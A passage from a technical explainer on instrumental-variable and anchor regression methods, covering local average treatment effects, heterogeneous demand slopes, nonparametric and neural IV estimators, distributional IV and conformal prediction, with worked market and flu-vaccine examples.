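
For linear models, this is anchor regression with γ = 1 + 1/α, so γ = 4 corresponds to α = 1/3. The new part is the source of the instrument.

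A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is rotated. A researcher can therefore rotate each picture by a random angle and use the angle as an instrument. It meets the three usual conditions: it changes the picture, affects the correct label in no other way, and is unrelated to any hidden cause. Because the angle is also unrelated to the label, it shows only that the features that change under rotation have no net effect. The effects of the other features remain undetermined, so instrumental variables alone would have infinitely many solutions. Minimizing the ordinary squared error then selects the solution that predicts best.

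Akbar and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with normal disturbances, this never increases the causal excess risk compared with OLS. It reduces the risk if the random changes affect features correlated with the disturbance. With W as a valid instrument in the running market, γ = 4 reduces the causal excess risk from 0.67 to 0.17, although the estimated slope is still only half the causal slope.

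Their experiments compare the method with OLS or its equivalent for neural networks, with augmentation alone, and with several methods for predicting in new environments:

- In a simulation with 32 explanatory variables and 2,048 observations, they added random noise in the 31 directions that do not affect the outcome. Augmentation alone brought the estimates closer to the truth and IV-like regression brought them closer still. Pure instrumental variables were unstable. A moderate α worked best, and the extra gain nearly vanished when the noise was very weak or very strong.
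- In 12 datasets from an optical device, a laptop screen shows images of nine pixels and a light sensor measures their brightness, while a hidden variable controls two lamps that disturb the camera and the sensor. With 1,000 observations from each dataset and random noise on the pixels, IV-like regression did better than all the alternatives.
- In a set of handwritten digits, colour goes with the label in the training data and against it in the test data. Small random changes in hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position helped, and IV-like regression with α from cross-validation had the best overall result.

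The simulation makes the task easy for the method, because once 31 of the 32 directions are known to be irrelevant, only the size of the effect is left to find. The optical experiment is harder to interpret. Noise on the pixels would change the brightness if the screen displayed it, so the outcome is not strictly invariant. The noise also had a tenth of the covariance of the pixels. In a linear model, adding such noise divides every OLS coefficient by 1.1, and IV-like regression divides them all by a larger number. Part of the improvement may therefore come from shrinkage alone, which would help whenever hidden causes make the OLS coefficients too large, although most of the datasets needed squared terms, for which the arithmetic is less simple.

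### Nine databases from intensive care

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of anchor regression so far. It combines nine hospital databases from the United States, Europe and China, with 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. Hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and how they treat them, so a model that works in one hospital often does worse in another. For example, doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to very ill patients, so the drugs are associated with a higher risk of death, but the strength of this association depends on each hospital's policy.

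The researchers predicted two blood measurements, creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble) and lactate, some hours ahead. They also predicted the onset of kidney injury and of circulatory failure. The anchor was the database a patient came from. They predicted each of six core databases from the other five. They used the remaining three only for testing because these were the least similar: a network of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections. They tried both linear anchor regression and a new version built from decision trees.

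For creatinine, the tree-based version reduced the squared error by about 1% in four of the nine databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear version reduced it by 1–3% in three databases and by less in two others. Results for the other outcomes were similar but mixed, and in some databases the method did not help.

To judge whether 1% matters, the researchers calculated how many of its own patients a hospital would need to train a model as good as the one trained on outside data. In the best cases, anchor regression roughly doubled that number. But at the children's hospital, where the error fell most, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched the outside model, even when the outside model used anchor regression. A hospital that differs so much from the others would do better to collect a few hundred records of its own than to search for the right γ. For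 five of the six core databases, matching the outside model would take between about 1,500 and 15,000 local patients.

These gains are also upper limits, because the researchers picked the best γ for each database after seeing the results. When they instead chose γ by leaving out one core database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for similar hospitals but too small for the three dissimilar ones. Choosing γ from prior knowledge about the size of shifts was no better, because in the linear models each tenfold increase in the ordinary penalty on large coefficients reduced the best γ about tenfold, so γ no longer had a fixed meaning as the size of a shift.

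Using diagnosis codes as anchors improved some of the predictions, a more encouraging result than the theory suggested. These codes are not outside variables, because hospitals assign them at the end of a stay and what happens to the patient affects them.

### When the next shift comes from another direction

An error about the direction of a shift is more serious than doubt about its size, because it can make the protection harmful. The table shows that a rough guess of the size can be good enough. Suppose the analyst uses W as the anchor, expects larger cost shifts, and adopts the slope of -0.5, but demand becomes more erratic instead and the variance of U doubles from 2 to 4. The error then increases with the amount of protection against cost shifts, from 2.22 for OLS to 2.89 for the slope of -0.5 and 4 for the structural slope.

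Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the hidden common cause shifts and the true causal coefficient predicts worse than OLS at every size of shift. In the market, the safest slope for large demand shifts is +2, the slope of the supply curve, because it keeps the error at 4 however large the shifts become. A forecaster could obtain this slope by using the taste shifter Z as the anchor. The forecaster can learn from the data how the market responded to W and to Z, but not which of them will shift next.

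In the running market example, anchor regression with both W and Z as anchors gives a slope of 0 for every γ, although the demand slope is -1. W accounts for half the variance of the sellers' disturbance and Z for half the variance of the buyers', so multiplying both by the same γ leaves the balance between the two sides unchanged. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call a coefficient that does not depend on γ anchor-stable. Their proof that such a coefficient is the causal effect requires a system without feedback, and some coefficient that makes the residual unrelated to all the anchors at once. The market fails both conditions. Only the second can be checked from the data, so an analyst needs to rule out feedback on other grounds before taking stability as a sign of causation.

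The guarantee also doesn't cover changes in the feedback itself. If a law stops sellers from reacting to the quantity they sell, the slope of -0.5 has an error of 2.25, while the structural slope still has an error of 2. If sellers instead react twice as strongly as before, the slope of -0.5 has an error of 1.19 and the structural slope has an error of 2, but OLS has a lower error than either, at 0.75.

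Analysts usually choose γ by holding out whole groups, such as days or hospitals, and seeing which value predicts them best. This works if the next hospital differs from the known ones in roughly the way they differ from each other. Akbar and colleagues tune α by cross-validation within the original data, and acknowledge that this is hard to justify when the aim is to predict under different conditions. If past groups are few or alike, a forecaster can at least calculate the errors for several plausible shifts, including some in directions in which the anchor never varied, before choosing a slope.

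## Whose response does an instrument measure?

The calculations so far have used the same response for every town, day or patient. In practice responses differ, and people often choose a treatment because they expect to gain more from it than others would. An instrument then measures the average response of the people or markets whose treatment it changes, and others may respond differently.

### A letter about flu vaccine

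The reasoning is simplest for a yes-or-no treatment. In an experiment that McDonald and Tierney published in 1992, randomly chosen doctors received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. Imbens uses the records of 2,861 patients from this experiment to explain a result that he and Joshua Angrist published in 1994. The letter is the instrument, the vaccine is the treatment, and a flu-related hospital visit is the outcome.

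Each patient belongs to one of four types:

- Compliers get the vaccine only if their doctor receives the letter.
- Always-takers get it with or without the letter.
- Never-takers go without it in both cases.
- Defiers get it only if their doctor does not receive the letter.

Let C and D be the shares of compliers and defiers, and let e_C and e_D be the vaccine's average effects on their hospital visits. Because chance decided which doctors got letters, patients with and without a letter include the same mix of types on average. If exclusion holds, the letter does not change the outcomes of always-takers or never-takers. It therefore changes

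average hospital visits by C e_C - D e_D

the vaccination rate by C - D,

and the instrumental-variable ratio is

(C e_C - D e_D) / (C - D).

Imbens and Angrist added a monotonicity assumption, which rules out defiers. D is then zero, and the ratio equals e_C, the average effect on compliers, which they called the local average treatment effect.

Defiers can make the ratio misleading. If the vaccine lowers the risk by 1 percentage point for compliers, who are 30% of patients, and by 5 points for defiers, who are 10%, the ratio is +1 point, so the vaccine seems harmful although it helps everyone. If only 1% of patients were defiers, the ratio would be about -0.9 points, which fits Imbens's remark that a small share of defiers distorts the ratio only slightly. Monotonicity is plausible in this experiment because a reminder is unlikely to discourage vaccination.

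Without the letter, 18.9% of patients got the vaccine, so that is the share of always-takers. With the letter, 69.2% still did not get it, so that is the share of never-takers. The remaining 11.9% are compliers. The letter lowered hospital visits by 1.5 points. Dividing this effect by the share of compliers, using unrounded figures, gives an effect on compliers of -12.5 points, with a standard error of 9.0. That standard error is probably too small, because the letters went to doctors and the data do not show which patients shared a doctor. Exclusion may also fail, since a doctor who has read the letter may take other precautions against flu.

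The records contain no outcomes for always-takers without the vaccine or never-takers with it, so the same assumptions only place the average effect for all patients between -24 and +64 points.

### Two valid instruments with different answers

Suppose a health service tries two ways of encouraging vaccination, letters to doctors and Saturday opening at clinics, and assigns each at random. The patients fall into four groups:

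| When patients get the vaccine | Share of patients | Effect on the risk of a hospital visit |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | -15 points |
| If their doctor receives a letter | 20% | -10 points |
| If their clinic opens on Saturdays | 20% | -2 points |
| Never | 50% | -1 point |

The letters raise the vaccination rate by 20 points and lower hospital visits by 2 points, so the ratio is -10 points. Saturday opening also raises the vaccination rate by 20 points but lowers hospital visits by only 0.4 points, so its ratio is -2 points. Both instruments are valid, but neither gives the average effect for all patients, which is -4.4 points.

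With enough data, an overidentification test would reject here, and an analyst might wrongly discard one of the instruments. If each measure reached a random half of the patients, 2SLS with both instruments would give -6, the average effect on the two responsive groups combined.

Some researchers doubt that the effect on compliers, known as the local average treatment effect (LATE), is worth knowing. The economist Angus Deaton wrote, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". Pearl asked whether its users care about compliers or have settled for the one group whose effect they can calculate. Imbens concedes that the focus on compliers comes from the limits of the data. He compares it to a drug trial that enrolled only men. Researchers should still report the trial's results, with a warning that women may respond differently. He admits that the comparison is slightly too favourable to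 instrumental variables, because we can tell who is a man but not who is a complier. He recommends reporting the effect on compliers together with bounds on the effect for the whole population.

How useful the estimate is for prediction depends on the policy. If the health service is deciding whether to write to every doctor, it needs to know the vaccine's effect on the letter's compliers, which is what the instrument estimates. The estimate of -10 is of little use for predicting the effect of making the vaccine compulsory, which would mostly affect never-takers.

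Even a policy that changes treatment for the same people as the instrument may have a different effect on a larger scale. The derivation assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, but widespread vaccination slows the spread of flu. Imbens cites an experiment that varied the size of job training programmes across labour markets and found that programme size substantially changed the average effect.

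### Demand slopes that differ between towns

The same reasoning applies to markets. *Non-Parametric Demand Analysis with an Application to the Demand for Fish* (1995), the working-paper version of the study by Angrist, Graddy and Imbens mentioned earlier, shows that the instrumental slope is a weighted average of the slopes of different demand curves. Take an instrument with two values, such as calm and stormy weather. In market i, let ΔP_i be the amount by which a storm raises the price, and let b_i be the average slope of demand between the calm price and the stormy price. The storm then changes the quantity by b_i × ΔP_i, so the ratio is

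instrumental slope = average of (b_i × ΔP_i) / average of ΔP_i.

If a storm raises the price twice as much in one market as in another, the first market gets twice the weight. The counterpart of monotonicity is that a storm does not lower the price in any market. Markets where it did would get negative weights.

The slope may also vary along a single demand curve, so the average runs over prices as well as markets. The weight on price p is

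Pr(calm price ≤ p < stormy price) / ∫ Pr(calm price ≤ r < stormy price) dr,

which is the share of markets whose price passes p on its way up, scaled so that the weights add up to one. A price that no storm ever makes the market cross gets no weight. An instrument that moves prices between 80 cents and a dollar therefore provides no evidence about demand at two dollars.

To see the effect of the weights, suppose half the towns in the running market have a demand slope of -0.4 and half have a slope of -1.6. Sellers in every town follow P = 0.5Q + V, and the raw-material price W is unrelated to a town's slope.

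| Towns | Demand slope | Change in price if W rises by 1 | Change in quantity if W rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | -0.4 | 0.83 | -0.33 |
| Half | -1.6 | 0.56 | -0.89 |
| Average | -1.0 | 0.69 | -0.61 |

The instrumental slope is -0.61/0.69 = -0.88, closer to zero than the average of -1. In towns where buyers respond strongly, the drop in sales pulls the price back down, so W moves the price less there and those towns get less weight. Gaarder and colleagues expect this to happen in many markets.

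The weights also depend on how sellers react to the quantity they sell. If a law stopped that reaction, W would move every town's price by the same amount and the instrumental slope would be -1. Such a law left the instrumental estimate unchanged when all towns had the same slope.

### Which average does a forecast need?

A regulator who raises the price by one unit in every town lowers the average quantity by 1, so a forecast based on the instrumental slope of -0.88 underestimates the drop by 12%. For a single town, the forecast would be wrong by about 0.5 or 0.7, depending on its type.

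For predicting the effect of a tax, however, -0.88 is the right average. A tax of 1 acts like a one-unit rise in W and lowers the average quantity by 0.61. The earlier formula, b/(1 - bc), gives exactly this change when b is -0.88 and the sellers' slope c is 0.5. With the true average slope of -1, it gives -0.67. The slope of -0.88 works because the instrument gives most weight to the towns where costs move the price most, and the tax moves prices in the same proportions. The match is exact only if sellers have the same slope everywhere.

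*Linear Supply and Demand in Heterogeneous Markets* (Gaarder, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2024) points out that if sellers differ too, the average effect of a tax depends on how the slopes of supply and demand vary together across markets. Matthew Masten proved in 2018 that even very good instruments do not reveal this joint pattern without further assumptions. An analyst who has records of past tax changes can avoid the problem by regressing quantity on the tax. Storm records don't allow this, because nobody knows what tax a storm is equivalent to.

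Nobody can observe the same market on the same day both with and without a storm, so Gaarder and colleagues bound the average slope by working out which calm and stormy outcomes could belong to the same market. Suppose that in calm weather half the markets have a price of 1 and a quantity of 4, and the other half a price of 3 and a quantity of 6. In stormy weather, half have a price of 2 and a quantity of 2, and half a price of 5 and a quantity of 5. A market with a calm price of 1 cannot have a stormy price of 5, because its buyers would then purchase more at a higher price. Its stormy price must be 2, which gives a demand slope of -2. The other markets must go from 3 to 5, which gives a slope of -0.5. The average slope is therefore -1.25, while the instrumental ratio is -1. Real data usually allow several pairings, so the method gives a range.

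They applied a version of this method to US sales taxes, using past tax changes as the instrument. If every market has the same slopes, the estimated elasticity of demand is 0.62 in absolute value. If slopes can differ across markets, the estimated average is between 0.71 and 0.96. Yet the estimated share of the tax that buyers bear stayed at about 91%. The estimated loss from sales that a small tax increase prevents also hardly changed, at about 5 cents per dollar of revenue. We would expect this from the example above, because a small tax increase resembles the past tax changes used as the instrument.

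### Policies that move other people

James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil started from the policy and asked which average it requires. Their policy-relevant treatment effect is

The effect of a policy change per net additional person treated is the change in the average outcome from the old policy to the new one, divided by the corresponding change in the treatment rate.

To connect this to an instrument, they ranked people by their reluctance to take the treatment, from 0 to 1. A person takes it if the encouragement they receive exceeds their reluctance. Vytlacil proved in 2002 that this assumption is equivalent to monotonicity, although it may look stronger. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* proves a similar equivalence for demand models with many goods, and concludes that the structural and experimental ways of describing these models differ mainly in culture and notation.

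Let m(r) be the marginal treatment effect, Heckman and Vytlacil's term for the average effect on people with reluctance r. The flu letter raised the vaccination rate from 18.9% to 30.8%, so the estimate from the letter is the average of m(r) for r between 0.189 and 0.308. The effect of any other policy that works by changing encouragement is also an average of m(r), but over the people whose treatment that policy changes. If the instrument takes many values, as distance to a clinic does, the analyst can plot the average outcome against the treatment rate and read m(r) over a range as the slope of the curve at each r.

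An instrument with two values gives only one average effect. A stronger campaign that raised the vaccination rate to 40% would reach the letter's compliers, who are 11.9% of patients, and another 9.2% about whom the experiment provides very little information. Magne Mogstad, Andres Santos and Alexander Torgovitsky proposed in 2018 that the analyst consider every function m(r) that fits the instrumental estimates and stated assumptions, and report the smallest and largest policy effects these functions allow.

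For the campaign, we might assume that the vaccine does not raise the average risk of the additional patients and that they benefit no more than the compliers did. The vaccine's average effect on them then lies between 0 and -12.5 points. The campaign would lower hospital visits by 1.5 to 2.6 points in total, or by 7 to 12.5 points per additional patient vaccinated, before allowing for sampling error. The second assumption is reasonable if reluctant patients are mostly healthy, but not if they are ill people who avoid doctors.

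### How control variables can spoil the estimate

Researchers often add control variables because the instrument is as good as random only among similar people. Christine Blandhol and three co-authors pointed out in *When Is TSLS Actually LATE?* (2022) that when responses differ from person to person, 2SLS with controls may not measure the effect on compliers.

Suppose there are three age groups of equal size, and the letter reaches the doctors of 40% of young patients, 70% of middle-aged ones and 40% of old ones. The researcher controls for age with a straight line. The best-fitting line predicts 50% for every group, so 2SLS treats the extra letters among the middle-aged as if they were random. Suppose also that everyone would have the same risk without the vaccine. The vaccine does nothing for compliers, who are 20% of each group, but it lowers the risk by 10 percentage points for always-takers,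 who are 30% of the middle-aged and absent from the other groups.

The 2SLS estimate is -2.9 points, although the vaccine has no effect on anyone whose behaviour the letter changed. If the letter instead reached 60%, 30% and 60% of the three groups respectively, the estimate would be +6.7 points, and a vaccine that harms nobody would appear dangerous. If everyone responded equally, the straight line would not bias the estimate here.

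Using a separate indicator for each age group solves the problem. Blandhol and her co-authors prove that, in general, the controls must be flexible enough to capture how the instrument varies with the characteristics being controlled for. With many characteristics, this can require more indicators than the data can support, in which case researchers need more flexible methods of predicting the instrument. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of winning avoids this difficulty.

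### Starting from what the instrument can change

Meixide and van der Laan (2026), in *Causal inference via implied interventions*, reverse the usual order. They begin with changes to the instrument and work out which changes in treatment these imply. If a share h of doctors receives the letter, the vaccination rate is

18.9% + h × 11.9%.

Letters can therefore produce any rate between 18.9% and 30.8%. To reach 25%, the health service would write to about half the doctors, and hospital visits would fall by 6.1% × 12.5, or about 0.8 points, compared with sending no letters. Letters cannot achieve a target of 40%, so the method finds the closest rate they can achieve instead of extrapolating. A weaker instrument gives a narrower range of achievable rates.

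This forecast does not require monotonicity. With a yes-or-no instrument and treatment, the change in the average outcome for each kind of patient is the change in their treatment rate times their instrumental ratio. The analyst then averages these changes across all kinds of patients. The formula holds even if there are defiers, because they would respond to the new letters as they did to the old ones. The analyst can also check from the data whether a target rate is achievable, but cannot check an assumption about what each patient would have done.

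Meixide and van der Laan warn that the result is not the effect of assigning the treatment independently of people's circumstances. In the population with four groups, writing to every doctor while clinics stay closed on Saturdays would bring the vaccination rate to 30% and lower hospital visits by 3.5 points compared with no vaccination. Vaccinating 30% of patients at random would lower them by only 1.3 points, since many doses would go to people who gain little. A tax, which leaves the market's own behaviour in place, differs in the same way from a price set by a regulator.

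An earlier version of the paper applies the method to data on 16,403 people from a 2008 lottery in Oregon for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It estimates that selecting many people instead of few would raise enrolment from 8% to 27% among people with no earlier diagnosis of depression or anxiety, and from 5% to 36% among those with one. The share of people who saw a primary-care doctor within a year would rise from 58.8% to 63.8%. These estimates require few assumptions because they forecast only the effect of adding lottery places. They don't predict what would happen if a state enrolled everyone.

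### Treatments made of several parts

An instrument's estimate may not apply to other interventions, even if everyone responds to treatment in the same way. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) studies treatments that are sums of different components, such as years of schooling, calories or national income. Suppose a year of general schooling raises wages by 4% and a year of vocational training by 12%, but the records contain only total years. If a school-attendance law adds 0.9 years of general schooling for every 0.1 years of vocational training, using it as an instrument gives an estimated return of 4.8% per year of schooling. New vocational colleges that added the two in the opposite proportions would raise wages by 11.2% per year of schooling.

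In general, let component j have weight α_j in the total and effect β_j on the outcome, and let the instrument change it by δ_j. The instrumental slope is then

Σ β_j δ_j / Σ α_j δ_j.

The effect of raising the total by one unit is undefined until we specify how much each component changes. If component j changes by d_j, the effect is Σ β_j d_j. Tsao and colleagues identify two main cases in which this equals the instrumental slope. In the first, every component has the same effect per unit of the total, so the mix doesn't matter. For schooling, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises wages as much as an extra year of high school. In the second, the policy changes the components in the same proportions as the instrument did. They consider this case contrived, but it is less so when the policy extends the instrument, for example by raising the school-leaving age another year.

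They also stress that the gap between the estimate and the policy's effect can be arbitrarily large. They show this in one of their simulations, where an intervention raises one component by two units and lowers the other by one. But if the instrument and the policy each raise some components and lower none, the estimate and the policy's effect, both per unit of the total, are weighted averages of the component effects. The gap then cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest component effects, which is 8 percentage points in the schooling example.

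Comparing instruments sometimes reveals the problem, because instruments that change the mix differently give different slopes. In simulations with 1,000 observations, an overidentification test at the 1% level worked well with two strong instruments but rarely rejected if either was weak. Most of the simulated datasets had a first-stage F of at least 10 even when both instruments were weak by the paper's definition. Two attendance laws that add the same mix of schooling would give the same slope, so comparing them would not reveal the problem however many observations the researcher collects, and both would give the wrong forecast for the vocational colleges.

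## What changes when the relation is not a straight line?

A single slope can hide large differences in steepness along a demand curve. Buyers might ignore small price rises but leave in large numbers once the price passes a dollar. The instrumental-variable slope averages the flat and steep parts, so an analyst who wants to forecast sales at a particular price needs to estimate the curve itself.

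Write demand as Q = f(P) + U, where f is an unknown curve. If the instrument W is valid, U averages zero at every value of W, so f must satisfy

E[Q - f(P) | W] = 0.

In a linear equation, W and U only had to be uncorrelated. The new condition also rules out, for example, a U that tends to be high when W is far from its mean in either direction. Econometricians call the search for f nonparametric instrumental-variable regression because it does not assume a formula with a fixed number of coefficients.

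### Why very different curves fit almost equally well

For each value of W, the average quantity in the data equals the average of f over all the prices that occur at that value. In the running market, those prices scatter around (2/3)W with a standard deviation of 2/3. The analyst therefore sees only averages of the demand curve over a range of prices and has to recover the curve from them.

The blur hides almost anything that happens over a short range of prices. Compare the true curve, f(p) = -p, with a rival, f(p) = -p + sin(6p), which adds a wave of height 1 that repeats every 1.05 units of price. If the price rises from 0.26 to 0.79, the quantity falls by 0.5 on the true curve and by 2.5 on the rival. But in data from the running market, the average of Q - f(P) given W is zero for the true curve and never more than 0.0003 from zero for the rival. Even with a test designed for this one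 rival, the analyst would need more than 100 million days of data to reject it. Longer waves are easier to detect:

| Length of a wave of height 1 in the demand curve | Height that remains in the average quantity given W |
|---|---|
| 6.3 | 0.80 |
| 3.1 | 0.41 |
| 2.1 | 0.14 |
| 1.05 | 0.0003 |

This problem is ill-posed, meaning that tiny changes in the data can cause large changes in the solution. To recover the shortest wave, the analyst would have to multiply what remains of it by about 3,000, which would multiply the sampling noise by the same amount. A stronger instrument helps a great deal. If prices scattered half as widely at each value of W, the same wave would keep 14% of its height.

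The usual remedy is regularisation, which means preferring smooth curves to rough ones that fit about equally well. The analyst can add a penalty for roughness or allow only a few terms. With P, P² and P³ as explanatory variables and W, W² and W³ as instruments, ordinary 2SLS estimates the coefficients of a cubic curve. Even a modest bend is harder to estimate than a slope. In the running example, W explains a third of the variance of P, but W² explains only a ninth of the variance of P². If buyers really do react sharply at one dollar, regularisation will spread the reaction over neighbouring prices.

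Regularisation is useful only if there is a single right curve to approach. A condition called completeness guarantees this. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* takes it from a 2003 paper by Whitney Newey and James Powell. Under completeness, the only function of the price that averages to zero at every value of the instrument is the zero function. The difference between any two curves that satisfy the equation above averages to zero in this way, so the two curves must be the same. The running market meets the condition, but the storm indicator at the Fulton fish market does not. The indicator has only two values, so it supplies only two averages, which can determine a straight line but not a curve.

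Even when completeness holds, a small error in the assumptions can lead the analyst to the wrong curve. Suppose the raw-material price had a tiny direct effect on demand, equal to 0.0003 × sin(4W). The rival curve would then fit better than the true one, however many days the analyst recorded. *Reinterpreting demand estimation* cites a general result by Deaner that the range of curves that remain possible can be large even if the violation is known to be small.

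### The mistake of curving the second stage

We cannot extend 2SLS to a curved relation by predicting the price from W and then fitting a curve of quantity against the predicted price. This method, which econometricians call the forbidden regression, fails because a curve's average value over a range of prices generally differs from its value at the average price.

Suppose demand is Q = 30 - P² + U. When the raw material is cheap, the price is always 2, and the average quantity is 26. When it is expensive, the price is 1 or 5 with equal probability, and the average quantity is 30 - 13 = 17. The average prices are 2 and 3. An analyst who squares these averages gets 4 and 9, attributes the fall of 9 units in quantity to a rise of 5 in the squared price, and estimates a coefficient of -1.8 when the true one is -1. The correct first stage predicts P² directly. The averages of P² are 4 and 13,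 so the estimate is -9/9 = -1.

A more flexible second stage does not solve this. If it relates quantity to predicted prices, it will fit the blurred curve, in which a wave of length 2.1 has 14% of its true height.

### How the main estimators work

The control function approach, which goes back to work by James Heckman in the 1970s, keeps the actual price in the regression and adds a stand-in for the disturbance. The analyst regresses price on W, then regresses quantity on both price and the residual from the first regression. If two days have the same residual, any difference in price between them comes from W, so it is unrelated to buyers' keenness. In the running market example, the coefficient on price is -1, which is the true slope, and the coefficient on the residual is 1.5. Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method*, note that the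 control function and 2SLS agree in linear models but give different estimates in nonlinear ones.

For curved relations, Guido Imbens and Newey proposed in 2009 to replace the residual with the price's rank among the prices possible at the same value of W. This works if a single unobserved number determines the rank. In a market the price depends on two disturbances, U and V, so this requirement can fail. It is met if the sellers' equation is a straight line, even when demand is curved, because U and V then affect the price in the same proportions at every quantity. If the sellers' curve bends, those proportions change with the quantity and the rank can no longer replace the residual. The condition E[Q - f(P) | W] = 0 holds in both cases, so methods that rely on it are safer for markets with feedback.

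Neural versions of these methods began with DeepIV, which Jason Hartford and three co-authors published in 2017. One network learns the whole distribution of prices for each value of W. A second network represents the demand curve. To train it, the analyst draws many prices from the learned distribution, averages the curve over them, and adjusts the curve until this average matches the recorded quantities. Averaging the curve, rather than the prices, avoids the forbidden regression.

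A different approach turns the price into several features, such as P and P² in the example above, and runs 2SLS on those. Kernel methods do this with a very large fixed set of features and a penalty that keeps the result smooth. Gretton and co-authors (2020) instead use neural networks to learn the features. Training alternates between improving the instrument's features so that they predict the treatment's features, and improving the treatment's features so that their predicted values explain the outcome.

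Adversarial methods such as DeepGMM train a candidate curve f against a "critic" g, a function of the instrument chosen to make the average of g(W)(Q - f(P)) as large as possible. Under the moment condition, this average is zero for the true curve, whatever the critic. In the running market example, the candidate f(p) = 0 and the critic g(W) = -W give an average of 1/3, so the candidate is wrong. Training adjusts f to shrink the largest average that the critic can produce.

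Contests of this kind can be hard to train because each function keeps changing in response to the other. *Instrumental variable regression via kernel maximum moment loss* (Zhang, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2023) removes the contest by restricting the critics to a family for which a formula gives the best one. The analyst then minimises a single quantity, which is large when days with similar values of W have residuals of the same sign, the pattern a wrong curve produces.

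### Forecasting more than the average

Even a perfect demand curve gives only the average quantity at each price, and many decisions depend on the rest of the distribution. In the running example, if a regulator sets the price at 2, the quantity averages -2 and lies between -4.3 and 0.3 on 90% of days. A shopkeeper who wants to run out on no more than 5% of days would therefore need to stock 0.3 units more than the long-run average quantity. If the price happened to be 2 without any intervention, the shopkeeper would need to stock 1.9 units more than that average.

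Here the spread of U is the same at every price, so the average curve and the variance of U are enough. But if only loyal customers remained at high prices, sales might also become steadier. The method of Holovchak and colleagues, distributional instrumental variables (DIV), estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under a setting intervention. In terms of the market, it works as follows:

1. One network generates a price from W and random noise, and another generates a quantity from that price and more noise. Part of the noise is common to both, which represents hidden causes.
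2. Training compares simulated pairs of price and quantity with the recorded pairs at the same W. The score rewards simulated pairs that are close to the recorded ones, but also rewards spread among the simulated pairs, so that they do not collapse to a single point.
3. To forecast the outcome of do(P = p), the analyst puts p into the quantity network and draws fresh noise many times.

Step 3 gives the right answer only if the data determine the quantity network. Holovchak and colleagues prove that they do for a general class of models under two main conditions. At each value of W, the price must either always rise or always fall as a single unobserved number increases, as in the rank version of the control function. Every value of that number must also be possible at every price, which requires an instrument with a wide range. They can relax the second condition if the noise enters the outcome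 equation in a particular way.

Because DIV uses the whole distribution, it can use some instruments that 2SLS cannot. In one simulation, a single yes-or-no instrument affected two treatments, so the order condition for 2SLS failed. But the instrument also changed the shape of the treatments' distributions. With 10,000 observations, DIV estimated the two coefficients, whose true values were 1 and 2, with a combined error of 0.03.

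In another simulation, the treatment was

instrument × (α + 2H + noise),

where H is a hidden cause and α controls how far the instrument moves the treatment's average. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated average curve after training on 10,000 observations. HSIC-X is a method that looks for residuals independent of the instrument.

| Method | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
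| DIV | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| DeepGMM | 1.158 | 0.274 | 0.005 |
| DeepIV | 0.675 | 0.305 | 0.102 |
| Control function, nonlinear | 2.762 | 0.243 | 0.057 |
| HSIC-X | 2.693 | 0.333 | 0.344 |

With α = 0, the treatment is distributed symmetrically around zero for every value of the instrument. Any straight line through zero then averages to zero, so completeness fails and no method based on the moment condition could succeed. The results in the other columns are harder to explain. The outcome always lies between 0 and 1, so a constant guess of 0.5 would never have an error above 0.25. Three of the four older methods did worse than that at α = 1. Poor tuning or unstable training probably accounts for part of the gap. The noise also enters the outcome in a way that DIV allows for but most of the other methods do not.

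Holovchak and colleagues ran a more informative test on real cells, predicting the activity of one gene from nine others. The training data contained 11,485 undisturbed cells and nine smaller groups of cells. In each smaller group, experimenters had altered one of the nine genes. The researchers used the group label as the instrument. They then predicted outcomes in 50 further experiments that altered other genes. They chose these experiments because the resulting data differed most from the training data.

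| Method | Median squared error over 50 experiments | Largest squared error |
|---|---|---|
| DIV | 0.245 | 0.697 |
| DeepGMM | 0.247 | 0.530 |
| HSIC-X | 0.270 | 0.754 |
| Engression (a passive forecast) | 0.630 | 1.101 |

Three instrumental methods clearly beat the passive forecast, but the newest was no better than DeepGMM, and worse in the hardest experiment. Control functions failed badly, with median errors above 7. The test is also closer to an intervention that shifts variables than to one that sets them, since altering a hidden gene changes the nine recorded genes without fixing their values. The comparison did not include anchor regression, which is designed for such shifts.

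### Intervals that allow for a wrong curve

A forecaster may want a range that contains the outcome nine times out of ten, rather than a full distribution. Conformal prediction supplies such ranges without assuming that the fitted model is right. Suppose an analyst estimates a demand curve from some days and then records its absolute error on 99 other days. If the next day comes from the same process, the curve's absolute error on that day is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So with a probability of at least 90%, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded errors. The forecast interval is the curve's prediction plus or minus that 90th smallest error.

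Kato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Nonparametric Instrumental Regression*, adapts this to changes in how often each value of the instrument occurs. A tax reform, for example, could make high-tax days more common without changing how buyers behave. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee that its intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time at every value of the instrument, unless it allows infinitely long intervals. Kato therefore asks the analyst to choose a family of possible changes, such as any reweighting of four ranges of the instrument. The intervals then contain the outcome at least 90% of the time under every change in the family.

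Kato tried this on 96 observations of cigarette sales in US states, with the sales tax as the instrument for the price. With four ranges and a width that depends on the tax, the intervals covered 92% of outcomes under each of four tax distributions. Their average length was 1.3 to 1.5 on a logarithmic scale, or from about half the predicted sales to about double. Protecting against a richer family of changes often made the intervals infinite, because 96 observations were too few.

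The guarantee holds even if the estimated curve is wrong, so good coverage is not evidence that the curve is causal. The guarantee also does not apply under a setting intervention. In the running market example, an analyst who used the OLS forecast of 0 at every price would get a 90% interval of about -1.9 to 1.9. That interval is correct as long as nobody intervenes, but if a regulator set the price at 2, it would contain the quantity only 47% of the time.

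### Prices outside the observed range

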